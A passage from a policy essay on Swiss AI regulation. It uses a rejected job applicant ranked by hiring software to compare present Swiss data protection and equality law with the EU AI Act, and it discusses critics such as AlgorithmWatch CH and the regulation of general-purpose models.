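- *Transparency*: People have a right to know about a decision only if a machine made it alone. There is no general duty to label AI-generated content. The office considered the law insufficient at least for public bodies, and left open how far private companies should have to disclose more.
- *Discrimination*: The constitution's ban on discrimination binds the state but, apart from equal pay for women and men, not private parties. Parliament has protected people from private discrimination only on certain grounds or in certain fields.
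- *Risk assessment*: The Data Protection Act requires an impact assessment for risky uses of personal data. The treaty also covers effects on other human rights, democracy and the rule of law, even where a system uses no personal data.
- *Supervision*: Switzerland has several independent authorities, such as the data protection commissioner, but none is responsible for everything in the treaty.

These gaps are measured against a treaty that covers only part of the private sector. They show that Switzerland must legislate if it ratifies the treaty, but not that every company needs new duties.

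### What a rejected job applicant can do

Suppose an employer in Bern buys the hiring program from the St. Gallen firm in the earlier example. The program scores 300 applications, and a recruiter reads the top 20 and invites five people. A 55-year-old woman whom the program ranked 140th receives a standard rejection. She suspects the program marked her down for her sex or age.

Her suspicion is plausible. The Federal Office of Justice cites a program Amazon developed to find the best CVs. It systematically disadvantaged women because it had learned from ten years of unequal hiring. Leaving out the applicants' sex did not help, since the program could infer it from other details. Age is just as easy to infer, because someone with 30 years of professional experience must be at least 45.

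She would probably start with data protection law. The employer must tell her that it is collecting her data and why. It must tell her about an automated decision only if the decision was fully automated and has legal or other serious consequences for her. She could then give her view, demand that a person review the decision, and ask about the logic behind it. These rules on automated decisions don't apply if the program only helps a person decide, however important that help is.

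It isn't obvious whether the decision about her counts as automated, because a recruiter chose the five candidates but nobody read her application. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Swiss courts need not follow this broad reading. The employer can also avoid the duty to inform her by obtaining her express consent, although many legal scholars doubt that consent is voluntary in employment.

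Equality law gives a rejected applicant more help if the problem is sex discrimination. The Equality Act prohibits direct and indirect discrimination in hiring, so a program that penalises career breaks could break the law even if it never mentions women. An applicant who alleges discrimination can also demand written reasons under the Act, but an employer who does not understand the program's ranking may have little to tell her.

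Discrimination is harder to prove. In disputes over pay or dismissal, the Equality Act requires employees only to make discrimination plausible, and the employer must then disprove it. This rule does not apply to hiring. If a rejected applicant wins, the Act caps total compensation at three months' salary, however many applicants sue over the same job. That is a weak deterrent against software that can reject hundreds of people at once. Equality organisations and unions can also sue when discrimination affects a considerable number of jobs. This suits cases where a program repeats the same fault, provided the organisations can get the data to show a pattern.

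If the problem is her age, no specific statute protects her. She would have to argue that the discrimination violated her personality rights under the general provisions of the Civil Code and the Code of Obligations. A court could then order the employer to stop or to pay compensation. In 2016 the Federal Council declined to add a general ban on private discrimination or to make such cases easier to prove.

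To recover lost earnings under general liability law, she must prove damage, unlawful conduct, causation and fault. Causation would be very difficult to prove, since even a fair ranking might have left her outside the final five. The employer must hand over documents that she can describe precisely, but she cannot make broad requests in the hope of finding evidence. If the employer refuses without good reason, the judge can take that into account but need not presume that she is right. Where strict proof is impossible by the nature of the case, courts accept a strong probability instead. Suing the St. Gallen firm under product liability law would not help, because that law covers injuries and damage to property.

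Data protection law has some effect before anyone sues. According to a study that the Federal Office of Justice cites, some Swiss employers stopped introducing AI systems because the systems broke data protection principles. The data protection commissioner can also act without a complaint and prohibit unlawful processing. But his task is to enforce data protection law, not to check whether a hiring program treats men and women equally.

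### What the EU AI Act would change for her

If the same woman applied for a job in Munich after December 2027, when the EU AI Act's duties for hiring programs start, her position would compare like this:

| | Bern, under present Swiss law | Munich, under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the employer uses AI | Only if the decision is fully automated | Yes, even if the program only assists |
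| Explanation | The logic of a fully automated decision, or written reasons if she alleges sex discrimination | The program's role in the decision and the main reasons for it |
| Checks before use | A data protection impact assessment if the risk is high, with exceptions | The provider must check its data for bias, document the system and allow for human oversight |
| Emotion recognition at work | No specific ban | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
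| Compensation | Equality Act or general civil law | None under the Act itself |

The main advantage of the EU AI Act is that she would know about the program. The Act also requires someone to check for bias before she applies, which matters because most rejected applicants never sue. But its separate duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights falls mainly on public bodies and certain providers of essential services, so it does not apply to an ordinary private employer. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove harm from AI in court, but withdrew it in 2025.

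Much of her advantage in Munich would come from other laws. EU equality directives, more than two decades older than the AI Act, prohibit employment discrimination based on age, religion, ethnic origin and other grounds, and they ease the burden of proof, including in hiring. If Switzerland copied the AI Act without such rules, the woman would learn about the program but would still have a weak claim of age discrimination.

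The Federal Office of Justice's view partly supports the opponents of a general AI law. It thinks that protection against discrimination should not depend on whether a person or a machine discriminates, and that any stronger general ban on discrimination would also help against discrimination by AI. But such a ban would mean more regulation for employers, including those that use no AI.

### Is the present law clearer than a new one?

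The hiring example does not fit very well with Erich Herzog's claim that a principle-based framework gives companies legal clarity. An employer in Bern must ask whether its program counts as a prohibited system for monitoring behaviour, whether it uses data only for permitted purposes, whether it creates a high-risk profile and whether it makes automated decisions. Each question comes from a different rule with its own definitions. The Federal Office of Justice sees the number of limits these rules set as an advantage, but says their variety makes the law complicated.

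General principles also leave many questions to the courts. Legal scholars have argued for years about whether stand-alone software counts as a product under the Product Liability Act, and the Federal Supreme Court had not yet ruled on the question when the office finished its analysis. A judge can find a fair answer, but a company would rather know it before selling the software.

Federal officials have similar doubts about relying only on sectoral rules. OFCOM's *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024) reports on a questionnaire sent to 66 federal bodies, of which 41 replied. Eighty percent of respondents said that a purely sectoral approach was not enough. Some argued that uniform requirements would improve legal certainty and prevent conflicting rules across sectors. Others doubted that every sector could regulate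 in time, or thought a common approach would make better use of scarce expertise.

The result deserves some weight because these officials would have to write and apply the sectoral rules. But it doesn't amount to support for copying the EU AI Act, because the respondents wanted common solutions for the problems that sectors share and wanted each sector to solve its own. OFCOM concluded that the sectors were well placed because existing rules are technology-neutral, and that action was needed only at certain points.

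A new law would not necessarily be clearer either. The EU AI Act contains 68 definitions, and most of its technical standards are still missing. The Federal Office of Justice warns that legislation too focused on technical details can create the gaps it is meant to close. It prefers specific duties of care, such as those the government drafted for automated driving. Similarly, one sentence on whether AI-assisted rejections count as automated decisions would give an employer more certainty than a general principle or a long statute.

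### What the critics want

The most prominent Swiss critic is Angela Müller, who heads AlgorithmWatch CH and should not be confused with Jürg Müller of Avenir Suisse. Her organisation, founded in 2020, studies how algorithmic systems affect people and develops proposals for regulating them (Pannatier and Müller, 2024, *KI Rahmenbedingungen*). She and the other critics discussed here do not appear to answer Avenir Suisse by name. They mostly address the government and technology companies, and their arguments about existing law apply more directly to economiesuisse than to Avenir Suisse.

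AlgorithmWatch CH has called for a general equal-treatment law to address discrimination. Florent Thouvenin and Stephanie Volz of the University of Zurich call for one too, in a 2024 white paper that the Federal Office of Justice cites. They also suggest adding a rule against discriminatory data processing to the Data Protection Act and lightening the burden of proof. All three proposals could apply whether or not an employer uses AI. The scholars and the business federation can therefore both favour technology-neutral law but disagree about whether current law protects people well enough.

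AlgorithmWatch CH and the union syndicom also want employees to have more say when an employer introduces AI. A parliamentary motion of December 2023 took up their demands and called for stronger information rights and a right to sue collectively. The Federal Office of Justice thought a separate right to information and participation could make sense, because data protection law gives rights to individuals, while an AI system at work usually affects the whole staff. Beyond that, it saw a need for new employment law only on isolated points.

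Angela Müller's wider concern is the power of a few technology companies. In an interview with Heimann, *KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt* (June 2026), she argues that they combine economic, political and opinion-forming power in an unprecedented way. She wants conditions that AI companies must meet before their products reach the market, and further conditions for those who use AI. She also calls for publicly funded alternatives and support for journalism. In *Which AI do we want?*, she and Estelle Pannatier ask the Federal Council and parliament to consider democracy and sustainability as well as fundamental rights. Equality and liability law can do little about concentrated power, so the claim that existing law suffices hardly answers this part of her argument.

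The EU AI Act would not satisfy her either. She told Democracy Technologies that the Act is a product safety law that treats AI much like child car seats and hair dryers, and that its name wrongly suggests it regulates every aspect of AI.

The headline of Heimann's interview quotes her as blaming "intensive lobbying" for Switzerland's slow progress. Business groups have campaigned against an AI law, as economiesuisse's dossier and Swico's position paper show. But the government also had to analyse three options and consult many agencies, which takes time even without lobbying. Even if lobbying did cause the delay, that does not show that the business groups are wrong about the law.

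Some academic work also supports a more cautious approach. The Federal Office of Justice cites several works, including *Ein Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz*, a 2021 position paper from the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative, for the point that AI can correct human errors and help uncover unequal treatment. An employer can test a program on thousands of applications, which is hardly possible with a recruiter. If new duties drove employers back to reading CVs by hand, some applicants might be worse off. But this benefit depends on someone testing the program, which current Swiss law does not clearly require.

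In another article from 2021, Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger and five other legal scholars examined the need for action in Swiss law. The Federal Office of Justice draws on it to point out that, in criminal law, it is not always clear where a user's responsibility for an AI system ends and the manufacturer's begins. But the office doubts that a general rule could settle this sensibly for all technologies, and expects the courts to resolve much of it.

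### Models that belong to no sector

Sectoral regulation works best when an AI system has one purpose, but a general-purpose model has many. The EU AI Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different applications. The model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

If a hospital, a bank and the employer in Bern all used products built on the same model, and that model tended to underrate people with foreign names, sectoral rules could require each to check its own product. The health and financial authorities might each find part of the problem, but neither would be responsible for the model itself. The three users would probably repeat the same tests, without access to the training data that could explain the result.

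Technology-neutral law applies to AI developers to some extent. The Federal Office of Justice notes that collecting personal data on a large scale to train AI fits badly with data protection principles such as using no more data than necessary. A developer's overriding interest may justify the collection, depending on the case. Criminal and personality law can apply to what people do with a model. None of these laws requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

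The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of all general-purpose AI models and stricter ones on developers of models that pose systemic risks. Swiss users benefit indirectly when a developer sells the same model in Switzerland and the EU. Switzerland can therefore leave much of the regulation of developers to the EU, and a Swiss duty might achieve little against developers in California or China. But Swiss authorities have no corresponding powers if a problem mainly affects Switzerland.

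Linda de Ventura's motion in the National Council concerns severe risks from especially capable AI. Sectoral regulation is limited here, because neither a hospital regulator nor an equality law can prevent such risks. But a general Swiss AI law would have much the same limit, since most of the developers are abroad.

### Is the planned act still sectoral?

The planned act would not be sectoral in the ordinary sense, because all its subjects cut across industries. Whether it would be a horizontal AI law depends on what triggers each duty.

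If parliament extended the duty to inform people from fully automated to partly automated decisions, the rule would apply in every sector but would not be specific to AI. It could also cover a simple program that filters applicants by their grades. A general ban on discrimination would likewise apply in every sector and not only to AI. An opponent of AI-specific law could therefore accept both changes without contradiction.

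A risk assessment rule that fills the gap the Federal Office of Justice found, however, has to refer to AI, because it must also cover systems that use no personal data. It will probably apply across sectors. Supervising compliance with it would also be specific to AI, even if existing authorities share the work. A bill with both the rule and its supervision would contain a small horizontal AI law, whether parliament puts it in a separate statute or spreads it over several existing ones.

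A general Swiss AI law would still be far smaller than the EU AI Act if it required no product approval, set no detailed risk classes and placed few duties on private companies. The Federal Office of Justice suggested that Switzerland could limit the new assessments in the private sector to certain providers of essential services, as the EU does with its fundamental-rights assessment. The employer in Bern would then be exempt, and the rejected applicant would gain little from the law unless parliament also gave her a right to know that a program had ranked her.
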